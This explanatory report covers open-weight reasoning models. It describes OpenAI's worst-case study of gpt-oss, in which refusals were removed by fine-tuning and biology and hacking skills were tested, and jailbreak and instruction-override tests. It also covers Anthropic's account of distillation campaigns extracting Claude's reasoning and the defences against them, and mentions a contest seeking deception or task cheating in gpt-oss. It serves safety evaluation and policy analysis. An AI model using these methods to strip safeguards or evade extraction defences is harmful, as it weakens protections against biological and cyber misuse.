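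CAISI ran the weights itself, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, so DeepSeek's filter did not affect the results. The 94% compliance rate is therefore a fair estimate for someone who downloads R1-0528. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed, and their developers' safeguards may have blocked some requests, so the comparison with 8% partly reflects the difference between weights run without a filter and a protected service. Compliance rates also don't measure marginal risk.

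### Did hiding the traces slow open models?

Hiding o1's traces did not hold open models back for long. Before the end of 2024, Alibaba released QwQ-32B-Preview, an open-weight reasoning model that solved 50% of the AIME problems in DeepSeek's tests. R1 matched o1 in January 2025. It came four months after o1-preview, which is close to the average open-weight lag that Epoch AI measured for those years.

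The lag might have been shorter if OpenAI had shown the traces. Training s1 took only 1,000 examples and half an hour, so a university group could probably have built a good reasoning model within weeks of o1-preview's release. OpenAI's terms forbade using outputs to build competing models, but Lambert writes that American academics and open developers had grown less worried about such terms during 2024, and that nobody had taken action against the smaller ones. Hiding the traces may therefore have delayed small teams by up to four months. It made less difference to DeepSeek, which could run reinforcement learning on a large model.

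After January 2025, those teams could get traces from R1 for free and with permission. The s1 researchers generated new traces for the same 1,000 questions with R1 instead of Gemini, and the resulting model was better. OpenAI and Google hid their traces, which left DeepSeek as the obvious teacher for other open models. CAISI found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, though R1's price and performance would have attracted users anyway.

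Hiding a closed model's reasoning traces can still protect its lead in areas where it outperforms the best open model. In a later CAISI evaluation, published by NIST, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics test and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's private software engineering test, the scores were 44% and 78%. Access to GPT-5.5's traces might narrow the software engineering gap, but Lambert doubts that copying from another model can help as much as it once did. In large-scale reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power.

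## OpenAI releases gpt-oss, 2025

On 5 August 2025, a little over six months after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI published the weights of two reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as possible, tested the result and published its findings.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 116.8 billion weights, and the smaller, gpt-oss-20b, has 20.9 billion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 128 experts and uses four. The model therefore uses only 5.1 billion weights per token, which makes it fast and cheap to run, though the computer still has to hold all 116.8 billion in memory. OpenAI also compressed most of the weights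 to about four bits each. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, such as an ordinary laptop.

The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. Users can also read their full reasoning traces, which OpenAI hides in its closed models. OpenAI had not trained the models to follow its content rules in these traces, for the same reason it gave with o1, and it advised developers to filter or summarise the traces before showing them to the public.

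The table compares the two models with the original R1, using each developer's own results. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the models had no access to tools such as web search.

| Test | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 92.1 | 95.8 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 80.1 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 6.7 | 16.8 | 30.1 |

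A gpt-oss model that runs on a laptop could now beat R1 at competition mathematics and equal it in science. But the gpt-oss models recalled far fewer facts than R1, and when they lacked an answer they usually gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. On SimpleQA, the larger model answered 78% of the questions incorrectly.

### Why OpenAI returned to open weights

OpenAI argued in *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) that open models would help people who could not afford its closed ones or needed to keep their data on their own machines. It had already worked with the French telecoms company Orange, the data company Snowflake and the research centre AI Sweden on such uses. It also hoped that outside researchers would use the visible reasoning traces to develop ways of monitoring models for deception and misuse.

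OpenAI also gave a political reason for the release, saying it wanted capable open models "created in the US" to spread what it called democratic AI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, used similar language, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 with GPT-oss*. This suggests that OpenAI was worried about Chinese competition. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns to open source roots with new models* noted that the new models had the same licence as the wave of open models from China.

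OpenAI kept GPT-3 behind an API partly because sales paid for its research. It could release gpt-oss without giving up much of that income because it kept its best products closed. The larger gpt-oss model came close to o4-mini, a small closed model, but OpenAI also kept the stronger o3 closed. The gpt-oss models could not handle images or sound, and OpenAI directed customers who wanted those features to its API.

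### The worst-case study

OpenAI assessed the release under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which models need stronger safeguards. The framework tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which means speeding up AI research. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. In biology, for example, a model reaches this level if it gives novices enough extra help to create a known biological threat.

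The ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b was below High in all three categories, but attackers could fine-tune it after release. Developers of open models had usually tested how often the released version refused dangerous requests, which doesn't show what it can do once someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore asked how capable an attacker could make the model, and how that compared with what people could already use.

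Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI imagined an attacker with expertise in machine learning, access to specialist data and a computing budget of several million dollars. OpenAI had used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost about $4 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The imagined attacker could therefore spend about as much on computing to modify the model as OpenAI spent on computing to train it.

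The researchers then acted as attackers, using OpenAI's own training system. They first trained the model until it refused almost no unsafe requests, without making it less capable. They then developed it into two versions, one for biology, with extra training in web search, and one for hacking. OpenAI released neither. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from High in that category and they didn't expect further training to change that.

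### Biology results

Most of the biology tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in making a biological weapon, but in one the model had to write long answers to direct questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. In two others, it had to work out what had gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. ProtocolQA used published procedures, while TroubleshootingBench used unpublished ones from scientists' own laboratory work, so that the model could not have seen them in training.

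The table gives percentage scores. The human expert figures are OpenAI's baselines. On the two laboratory tests, these baselines are higher than a typical expert's score.

| Model | Written threat questions | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b before the extra training | 0.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b, worst-case version | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
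| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| OpenAI o3 with refusals removed | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 54 | 36.4 |

The original gpt-oss scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them. Removing the refusals raised the score to 62.5%, and web search and biology training added another nine points. Most of the dangerous knowledge was therefore already in the model. The extra training helped much less with laboratory procedures, where every model did worse than the experts.

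The worst-case version scored below o3 on all three tests, trailing it by 11 points on ProtocolQA. A fourth test used multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists rarely write down. The two models scored about a point apart on it, with gpt-oss ahead in Wallace and colleagues' results and o3 ahead in OpenAI's model card, which used a slightly different version of gpt-oss. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the worst-case gpt-oss was below High too.

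The comparison with other open-weight models was less clear. Two of the three did better than gpt-oss on the written questions, but none matched it on the laboratory tests. On TroubleshootingBench, even the original gpt-oss beat all three by a statistically significant margin. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, but thought it would not significantly advance what open models could do.

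The comparison probably exaggerates how much the worst-case gpt-oss adds. It could search the web and had extra biology training, while the three rival models had neither, and an attacker could improve those models too. In separate tests, SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave R1-0528 a web browser and found that the worst-case gpt-oss scored only three to five points higher on average.

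OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several other biology datasets, a reduction it had not made for o4-mini. Yet when Wallace and colleagues gave both models the same further training, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. This was discouraging for developers who hope to make open models safer by leaving out dangerous data. The researchers also suggested a more hopeful interpretation, that attackers might not gain much by putting the missing data back.

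### Cybersecurity results

Wallace and colleagues tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text, and with five simulated networks that required a series of linked steps. Training on 264 exercises barely helped. The improvement on professional-level exercises was within the margin of error, and the worst-case version scored three percentage points below o3. No model completed any of the simulated networks unaided, though OpenAI's two documents conflict on whether any succeeded with hints.

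The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too soon, problems that had little to do with hacking. Better software around the model could fix some of them after release, and the researchers had tried only fairly simple set-ups.

Repeated attempts could also make up for some of the weakness. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would solve 75% of the professional exercises if it had 367 attempts at each. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on someone else's live network would probably attract attention.

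### METR's review

Before it ran the final experiments, OpenAI asked three outside parties to review the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models. METR published an account of its review in October 2025.

METR read an early draft of the study, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts showing how o4-mini behaved after similar fine-tuning. It also questioned the researchers, but it did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve its account. METR removed a reference to the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

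METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests OpenAI was then using. An error in ProtocolQA could have affected whether OpenAI rated a model High. An earlier version of the test overestimated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added training data more similar to the test, in case the first attempt had not brought out the model's full ability.

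Other changes made the study easier to check. OpenAI described the imagined attacker more precisely and separated questions the model refused from questions it could not answer. METR had also asked OpenAI to show how scores changed when a model got more attempts, and credited it with doing so for one evaluation. OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, though METR's table adds up to eight.

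The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain how it chose them. This omission is the biggest weakness in the published case for release, because readers can see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests but cannot check OpenAI's claim that o3 was below High. METR described o3 as close to the threshold, so the margin for error may have been small.

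OpenAI also rejected a reviewer's suggestion to count every refusal by a closed model as a zero and let an open model fill in the missing answer. The aim was to estimate marginal risk, meaning how much an open model helps someone whose requests closed models refuse. OpenAI replied that closed models seldom refused the harmless stand-in questions, so the calculation would reveal little about real malicious tasks. OpenAI was probably right, but for the same reason, most of its tests could not measure how much protection refusals provide.

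METR also noted a risk that OpenAI had not asked it to consider. A biotechnology company could heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate research and release the new weights, giving others a much more capable model to start from.

### Each release raises the baseline

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. During the assessment, two other Chinese developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. On the test of tacit knowledge, the worst-case version of gpt-oss scored at least seven points higher than R1-0528 but only one or two points higher than Kimi K2. Because Kimi K2 was already available, releasing gpt-oss seemed to add less risk.

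For example, suppose a test of dangerous skills runs from 0 to 100, models become seriously dangerous at 60, and the best open model scores 40. Every developer agrees to release a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model available. Four companies then release models that score 45, 50, 55 and 60, in that order. Every company has followed the rule, but anyone can now download a seriously dangerous model. Measuring every release against the original 40 would have blocked the second model, and a fixed limit just below 60 would have blocked the fourth.

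Wallace and colleagues warned that the baseline set by other open models can rise, and they urged developers to consider absolute risk as well. OpenAI did so with gpt-oss by first asking whether the model could reach the High threshold, and then how much it would add to other open models. The threshold was therefore OpenAI's protection against a rising baseline, but outsiders can't check that protection while the criteria are secret.

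There is still a good case for considering marginal risk. In the example, withholding a second model that scores 45 would prevent almost no harm and deny legitimate users whatever the new model does better. An absolute standard alone would ignore this. The danger level can also change over time. A model that could break into many networks today might be much less dangerous in two years if defenders use similar models to find and fix the flaws first.

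This defence works best when a release adds nothing. In the example, each release added only 5 points, but together these additions raised open models to 60. The defence also assumes that other developers would have released their models anyway, which is less convincing if one company's release encourages rivals to publish something stronger.

### Why a stronger release would be hard to justify

On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent, a closed model that can carry out tasks on the web. OpenAI treated it as having High capability in biology and has treated its flagship models the same way since. Its Preparedness Framework requires such models to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm.

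OpenAI can run such safeguards on its own servers for a closed model, but for an equally capable open-weight model it would have to find safeguards that still work when an attacker controls the weights. Refusal training is not enough. Wallace and colleagues said developers would probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from fine-tuning a model for particular tasks. They also called for better public defences against biological threats and cyberattacks, since even small open models might eventually reach High.

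OpenAI could instead argue, perhaps correctly, that releasing an open model at the High level would make little difference because someone else had already released one. But this would use marginal risk to override the absolute limit, which would then no longer protect against the series of small steps in the example.

Cybersecurity soon became an obstacle too. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, its best models could not complete an attack on even a simulated network unaided. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, its models' capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach its High level of cyber capability. In September 2026 the security company Irregular tested the closed GPT-6 Astra and concluded that attackers could use it to do meaningful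 harm to real systems, although it did not break into fully hardened ones (*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*).

### After the release

OpenAI had arranged wide distribution, so on the first day developers could download the models from Hugging Face or use them through Amazon, Microsoft and many smaller hosts. Ruiz and Patel announced in *OpenAI's open-source models available on IBM watsonx.ai* that IBM was offering the larger model to its business customers alongside models from Meta and Mistral. These offers show that hosting companies expected demand, but not how many customers used the models. OpenAI's results impressed Simon Willison.

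Altman called gpt-oss-120b "the best and most usable open model in the world", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI launches red teaming*. Any lead it had was gone by December 2026, when the strongest open-weight models were Chinese. The release probably mattered more to organisations that wanted a small American model they could run themselves. It probably did little for the best Chinese developers, whose models were already close to gpt-oss-120b on many tests.

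In OpenAI's own tests, the unmodified gpt-oss models resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, but were worse at following a company's instructions when a user tried to override them. The larger model resisted one such attack 78% of the time and the smaller one 64%, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Cisco, which sells security products, tested both the gpt-oss models and gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair designed to classify harmful content. Cisco's *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* concluded that none of them gave adequate protection on its own. A business that runs gpt-oss therefore needs to add its own filters.

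OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems in gpt-oss-20b. Contestants had three weeks to look for behaviour such as deception or cheating on tasks, and OpenAI promised to publish a set of tests based on the confirmed findings.

Wallace and colleagues hoped other developers would use their method before releasing open models. ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, accepted the study in 2026, but it is unclear how widely developers have adopted the method. The method is expensive, and a developer that finds a serious danger must either withhold its model or publish evidence that the model is dangerous. Moonshot's later test of Kimi K3.1 Pro measured how much hacking skill the model lost without cybersecurity data, but not how much an attacker could add by fine-tuning.

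OpenAI does not appear to have released a general-purpose open-weight model stronger than gpt-oss by December 2026. Its main language-model releases that autumn, including GPT-6.1 Sol in September and GPT-6.1 Terra in October, were closed. Meta, once the leading American supporter of open weights, also kept its best model closed in 2026.

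## Chinese developers train on Claude's outputs, 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. All three companies release open-weight models, so if Anthropic is right, some of the abilities of these freely downloadable models came from a closed one. OpenAI had made a similar accusation about DeepSeek's R1 a year earlier but gave few details, while Anthropic published figures for each company.

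### The February accusation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax targeted Claude's skill at programming and multi-step tool use. Moonshot targeted the same skills, as well as data analysis, image recognition and computer use, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude explain the reasoning behind finished answers, grade answers against rubrics, and rewrite politically sensitive questions, such as those about dissidents, into versions that censors would accept. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from banned subjects.

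Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used resellers that control large networks of accounts. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it linked the traffic to each company with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's data to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

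Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic published one prompt that resembled those it had seen, but no real prompts, account records or internet addresses. Nobody else can tell how well it separated the developers' requests from those of the resellers' other customers. Nathan Lambert noted in Interconnects that Anthropic didn't say whether the requests came through the API, the chat app or its programming tool, Claude Code. Records of requests also can't show what a company did with the answers. The case against MiniMax is the most convincing on this point, because Anthropic says it detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

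Anthropic also used the post to argue for American export controls on advanced chips, which it already supported. It claimed that the Chinese developers' rapid progress didn't show that the controls had failed, because that progress depended "in significant part" on American models. The post included no response from the three companies.

### More companies and larger numbers

Anthropic next accused Alibaba, saying that operators linked to the company had used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. On 10 September, Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers in all and put Alibaba's total at over 151 million exchanges from May to July, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two Alibaba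 periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

The table gives Anthropic's September figures for five of the seven, as unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026) summarised them. Z.ai is also called Zhipu.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Alleged exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
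| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

Anthropic gave no figures for the other two. It said SenseTime had bought records of Claude conversations from data suppliers, and that MiniMax had run its own network of accounts through an undisclosed shell company.

According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek had switched since February from sending Claude requests in bulk to forwarding some of their own customers' requests and training on the responses. Anthropic says Moonshot forwarded nearly 300,000 requests in ten days and showed Claude's answers to its customers as Kimi's own. The forwarded material included working login details from an organisation linked to Russia's defence ministry. If the allegation is true, some people who tried Kimi on Moonshot's service were reading Claude's answers, so their impressions are weak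 evidence about Kimi itself. Tests of the downloaded weights were not affected.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Three American security agencies, including the FBI, had already issued a joint notice accusing six Chinese developers of systematic distillation since late 2024. China's foreign ministry called the American accusations groundless. The notice gives Anthropic's claims some support, though the agencies may have relied partly on what Anthropic and other companies told them.

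### What a developer can do with Claude's answers

Distillation originally referred to a 2015 technique in which a weaker model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger model assigns to every possible next token. After "The opposite of hot is", the stronger model might give "cold" 96%, "cool" 2%, and thousands of other tokens tiny shares of the rest. Claude's customers see only the token it chose, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers gets less information from each one. Lambert thinks "synthetic data" is a better name for the current practice.

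CNAS distinguishes four uses of a stronger model's outputs. The most familiar is as training examples. A developer might want 50,000 realistic office tasks, each with a good solution, and the internet doesn't contain nearly enough of them. Claude can write both the tasks and the solutions. Some developers may want only the tasks, for their own models to practise on in reinforcement learning.

A developer can also collect a model's reasoning traces, but Anthropic hides Claude's full traces. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to explain finished answers. Those explanations are probably less useful than full traces, because Claude would have written them afterwards and likely left out any failed attempts.

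In data cleaning, a developer uses the stronger model to remove duplicates, errors and faulty reasoning from text it already has. Lambert says most distillation is of this fairly harmless kind, in which a developer uses a great many tokens to get a few good ones. A large number of exchanges can therefore produce a small training set.

The fourth use is grading a model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check a sum, but checking whether a model has translated a large program into another programming language without breaking any features is much harder, and a stronger model can do it. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade against lists of criteria, which suggests that it was trying this. Lambert thinks it very unlikely that DeepSeek was using Claude to grade a live training run, because its access was spread over too many accounts. He suspects a small team was experimenting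 without much of the company knowing.

### How much text 16 million exchanges contain

Anthropic did not say how long the exchanges were. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. Multiplying Anthropic's exchange counts for all three companies by the same range gives about 165 to 415 billion.

For scale, DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 800,000 samples, which Epoch AI estimated at 6.4 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned their open model Olmo 3 on about 20 billion tokens.

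| Developer | Exchanges by February | Estimated tokens | Compared with R1's set | Compared with Olmo 3's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 to 4 billion | 0.2 to 0.6 times | 0.1 to 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 to 85 billion | 5 to 13 times | 2 to 4 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 to 325 billion | 20 to 51 times | 7 to 16 times |

CNAS argued that even if the total were divided among the three companies, each would have "orders of magnitude" more tokens than R1's whole fine-tuning set. An equal split of Lambert's estimate would give each company 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times R1's set, which is roughly one order of magnitude. More importantly, the actual split was far from equal, with MiniMax making almost four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek less than 1%.

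The claim therefore holds for MiniMax but not for DeepSeek, whose model CNAS used for the comparison. DeepSeek's share was 150,000 exchanges, less than a fifth of the 800,000 samples in R1's training set, and this comparison doesn't depend on Lambert's guess about length. Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect on its next model, but thought the amount collected by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model. He considered it very reasonable for a fine-tuning set to be ten times the size of Olmo 3's.

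These estimates could be too high or too low. If Claude only gave a mark out of ten, the exchange might contain very little text worth training on, and developers throw away many of the answers they collect. But Anthropic counted only the requests it detected, and the same developers may have used other American models.

DeepSeek's part looks much larger in the September figures. Its 12.1 million exchanges in July were about 80 times its total in the February accusation, and at Lambert's rate they would contain 120 to 300 billion tokens. Alibaba's exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion. But Lambert's rate is less reliable here, because ordinary customers wrote many of the requests that DeepSeek and Moonshot allegedly forwarded, and those may have been much shorter.

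The amount of text is also a rough measure of how much a developer gains. Researchers have often found that training on a particular stronger model's answers unexpectedly made the weaker model worse. Lambert considers it a research problem in its own right to work out which answers to use and how to combine them with other data.

### The dispute over how much it matters

CNAS believes distillation gives Chinese developers faster and larger gains than they could make alone. It points out that these are capable companies in a fiercely competitive market, and that it would be a "remarkable strategic error" for them to run such large operations without benefiting. This is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit is large, because distillation would be worthwhile even if the answers were worth only slightly more than they cost.

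A shortage of chips makes Claude's answers more valuable to Chinese developers. When Claude writes a million training examples, American data centres do the computing, and the Chinese developer can use its own chips for something else. Lambert agrees with CNAS about this, and thinks it is far easier for a Chinese company to get access to a forbidden API than to smuggle in and set up tens of thousands of processors.

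CNAS also cites a researcher at Fudan University who urged Chinese AI companies to give up their "reliance on shortcuts", and a former ByteDance engineer who appeared to confirm that distillation was widespread. It adds that China has few companies selling expert-written data and training environments, which suggests that developers get this material from American models instead. This last point has weakened since CNAS published its report in June. In August, Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) described a fast-growing market in which American data companies sell to Chinese developers. Lambert based this partly on rumour and said the market's size was still very uncertain.

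CNAS notes that once one Chinese developer has trained a skill into its open-weight model, others can distil that model freely. Anthropic would therefore have to stop nearly every distillation campaign to keep a skill out of open models.

Lambert accepts that distillation can suddenly and greatly improve a model at a skill its developer doesn't yet know how to train. But he doesn't consider it crucial to the Chinese developers' success, mainly because in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own attempts, which Claude can't make for it. The developer still needs the software and hardware to run those attempts.

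CNAS and Lambert disagree less about this than they first appear to, because Claude can still write the practice problems and grade the attempts. Its answers can also prepare a model for harder problems. In the training method DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its attempts are wrong. If fine-tuning on Claude's solutions first helps the model get two of the 16 right, it can learn from that problem. The developer still has to pay for the attempts, but the model learns more from them.

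Lambert's other main explanation is that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic often take months. Suppose an American developer finishes a model in January and releases it in May, and a Chinese developer reaches the same level in April and releases its model that month. The public sees the Chinese model first, even though it was three months behind. On this view, Anthropic and OpenAI make open-weight models look closer to their own models than they are by testing their own for longer before release.

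He also credits the skill of the Chinese teams, and thinks Z.ai cares slightly more about public benchmarks than its American rivals do, since high scores affect its share price. None of this rules out distillation. CNAS admits that it can't separate the two explanations by comparing models, because Chinese models would do well in coding and science whether their makers had copied those skills or concentrated on them.

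Distillation probably saved some developers time on particular skills, especially the coding and tool use that MiniMax sought from Claude. There is much less evidence that it explains why Chinese developers as a group have stayed within a few months of American ones.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and later published its weights. The model quickly became the main example in the dispute. It has about 750 billion weights, roughly a third as many as Moonshot's Kimi K3, but it outperformed K3 on many benchmarks and Claude Fable 5 on some.

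For GLM-5.3, Z.ai kept the base model from GLM-5.2, which it had released in June, and said "Scaling post-training is all we did". Post-training is everything a developer does after the model has learned to predict text, mainly fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Z.ai said it had used more training environments, more varied tasks and more computing power. Lambert found this credible, because a company can't get environments, or the systems to run them at scale, by copying another model's answers. He added that GLM-5.3 handles only text and is probably narrower than Fable, which would have made high coding scores easier to reach.

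Anthropic, however, alleged in September that Z.ai had used 273 fraudulent accounts to target Claude Fable's hacking skills, then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 when Anthropic strengthened Fable's protections. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) repeated the allegation that Z.ai had distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

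Both accounts could be true, since training on Claude's answers is a form of post-training. The alleged campaign ran in June and July, when Z.ai was presumably working on the new model, so the dates are also consistent with both accounts. At Lambert's rate, 3.4 million exchanges would contain 34 to 85 billion tokens, more than Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set.

However, GLM-5.3's hacking skill probably doesn't all come from Opus 4.6. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% of the tasks on one of Anthropic's tests, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded at none. The extra skill could have come from answers that Z.ai collected from Fable before Anthropic blocked it, from another company's model, or from Z.ai's own reinforcement learning. A model can also become better than the model whose outputs it was trained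 on. Lambert notes that Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once ahead of Opus, largely because Anthropic had trained it so well on Opus's outputs. Nobody outside Z.ai can tell how much each source contributed without seeing the company's training data.

There are similar doubts about the accusation against Kimi K3. KultureGeek reported in October that, after Moonshot released K3 in July, the American government accused the company of copying the abilities of one of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's count of 23 million exchanges runs to the end of July, so Moonshot can't have used all of them for K3.

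Lambert calls Kimi a "pretraining masterpiece", meaning that its strength comes mostly from the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of general text. Claude's answers could have supplied some of that text, but probably not much. They are a more plausible source of K3's coding and tool use, abilities that Moonshot was accused in February of seeking from Claude. This agrees with Zvi Mowshowitz's view of K3.

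### Do distilled models lose their safeguards?

Anthropic's main safety argument is that a distilled model gains Claude's abilities without its safeguards. In February, Anthropic said such models were unlikely to keep those safeguards. In October, it claimed more narrowly that developers had released distilled models without safeguards strong enough for what the models could do.

Distillation can't copy most of Claude's protections, because the account checks, filters and monitoring run on Anthropic's servers. It could copy Claude's refusals if the developer collected them. But a company that wants a model that is better at programming collects answers to programming questions, and its model doesn't learn when to refuse from those. How often the new model refuses dangerous requests depends mainly on what its own developer does next.

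Z.ai took steps to limit misuse of GLM-5.3. It trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and in Anthropic's tests the model as released refused them about as often as Anthropic's own models did, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Z.ai also let selected security partners examine the model before wider release, and said it filters requests and monitors reasoning traces on its own service.

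Anthropic's researchers then weakened the refusals in GLM-5.3's downloaded weights, and the model kept most of its ordinary abilities. But OpenAI had done much the same to its own gpt-oss, so this weakness comes from releasing the weights, not from distillation. If Z.ai had distilled Claude and offered GLM-5.3 only through an API, it could have kept its filters in place.

Distillation can still increase the danger by giving an open-weight model a hazardous skill sooner than its developer could have trained that skill alone, though how much sooner remains unknown. Bahrad Sokhansanj, in a commentary first published by Lawfare, argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict models because of it.

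### Anthropic's defences

In August, Lambert wondered why American developers were asking the government for help when they had not yet fixed known weaknesses that exposed their models' reasoning. Anthropic began introducing its main changes at the end of that month, and on 12 October it said the changes had cut the amount of data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%.

Anthropic concentrated on protecting Claude's reasoning traces, which it considers the most valuable material for distillers. API customers receive these traces encrypted and send them back with their next message so that Claude can resume its reasoning. Anthropic now checks that a returned trace still belongs to the conversation that produced it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, this check applies to accounts created since 31 August on several recent models, and to all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and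 Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that created a trace or a linked account can use it. Anthropic also prevents older models with weaker protections from reading newer models' traces.

Anthropic uses two classifiers, models trained to recognise a particular kind of request, to detect attempts to extract Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says they are about as robust as the classifiers that stop Claude from helping to build biological weapons, and that they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, so that repeated attempts cost money.

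These measures also cost Anthropic revenue. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. This helps counter the suspicion that Anthropic complains about distillation while willingly selling the tokens used for it.

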